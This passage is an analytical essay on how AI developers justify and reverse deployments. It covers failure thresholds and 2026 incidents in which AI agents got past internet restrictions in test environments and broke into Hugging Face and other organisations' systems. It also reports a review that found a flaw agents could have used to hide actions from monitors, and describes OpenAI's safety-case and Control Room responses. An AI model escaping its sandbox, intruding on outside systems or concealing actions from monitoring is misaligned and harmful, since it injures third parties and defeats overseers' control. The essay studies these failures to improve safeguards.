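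After release, the harm from a false claim depends on how often the system fails, how much people use it and how long the fault goes unnoticed. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day and fails on 1 in 100 will fail about 100 times if the company stops it after a day, but about 3,000 times if the company takes a month.

Huo and colleagues report that many of an agent's failures show up only in the record of its steps, so checking its final answers isn't enough. They also find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. Monitoring therefore has to check the 500 claims and also look for kinds of harm that none of them covers.

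The company should decide in advance what would reverse the approval. Suppose the accepted claim is a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and the company will withdraw the agent if it fails five or more times in a week of 1,000 uses. This would happen in about 0.4% of weeks if the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and in about 97% of weeks if it is 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 1,000, there is about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm over a year, so the company may prefer a higher threshold or a quick investigation before a full withdrawal.

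Without a rule like this, the people responsible can explain away each failure as it occurs. The EU Code's requirement to state when a justification would no longer hold is useful for the same reason. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes a broader commitment by the company to slow or stop development or deployment when going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". Outsiders can hold a company to such a commitment more easily if it also says which observations would count as evidence of that risk.

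Reversing a deployment also requires a fallback, such as an earlier version or employees who can still do the work. A company that has dismissed those employees may keep a faulty agent running because stopping it would be worse.

Stopping an agent does not undo its past actions, and Gulf News notes that another system may still carry out a payment instruction the agent sent earlier. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable". For those risks, monitoring after release comes too late to be the main safeguard. The company has to establish the relevant claims before release, or design the system so that a false claim would not cause the harm.

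### Test environments that were less isolated than assumed

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that they had accepted and relied on a false claim that models in their test environments could not reach outside systems. In July, OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions on their internet access during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations.

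The July tests used models with reduced safeguards. Such tests can be reasonable, since a developer may want to know what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. But the decision to reduce the safeguards depended on the claim that the environment was isolated. Because that claim was false, the tests ran without their main remaining protection.

OpenAI discovered the problem too late to prevent the harm. According to its technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

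The company then re-examined much more than the environment that had failed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it paused research-cluster work in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

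This was a sensible response to a possible common cause, because the same weakness could have affected other work in the clusters. But OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

When an alert about one of its most capable models indicates a serious security breach, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Many approval processes instead let a system keep running until someone proves that it is unsafe.

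In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI's own monitoring detected the problem, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, published by the Russian news site The Insider. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments.

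Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is much weaker than a claim of complete isolation, but it is easier to support because only one of the two safeguards, isolation or monitoring, has to work.

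Even the second safeguard had been less reliable than it seemed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

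By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It had also cut off its most advanced models from the live internet during training, so it does not need to trust a filter to tell permitted connections from forbidden ones. The claim that the whole cluster is cut off can still be false, and OpenAI now tests it continuously and says that developers should not rely on isolation alone.

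### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

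Feakins and colleagues had criticised AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. The proposal partly answers them, but it leaves out deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

Several of the guidelines would limit the damage from a false claim. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, so that investigators could reconstruct an incident. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, and that several senior managers could each veto a run. Developers would also be able to trace everything they had used a misaligned model for. A model that wrote training data or graded other models could have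 passed on its faults, so shutting it down might leave the same faults in its successors.

thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was wary of the reliance on lists of risks, and wanted an attempt at harmful behaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would also reveal false claims sooner. If safeguards stop 19 attempts out of 20, a developer that records only the successful ones has a twentieth of the evidence, and gets it only after harm has occurred.

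OpenAI put part of the proposal into practice in November with Control Room, a central system that authorises research work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. Control Room can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests, although The Insider reports that this protection initially covered only research on the most advanced models.

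The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system orders the shutdown. If OpenAI's August targets still apply, an alert may take 30 minutes to arrive and staff may take another 30 to assess it. The whole process would then take about an hour, and an instant shutdown would save only 1% of that. A monitor that orders the shutdown itself avoids the wait for staff, but its false alarms interrupt more legitimate work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system and no figures on how often false alarms have stopped tasks.

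OpenAI extended the idea to the whole industry around the start of December. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek trade press, reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, companies would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without triggering a new review. The proposal also does not settle who would enforce the thresholds.
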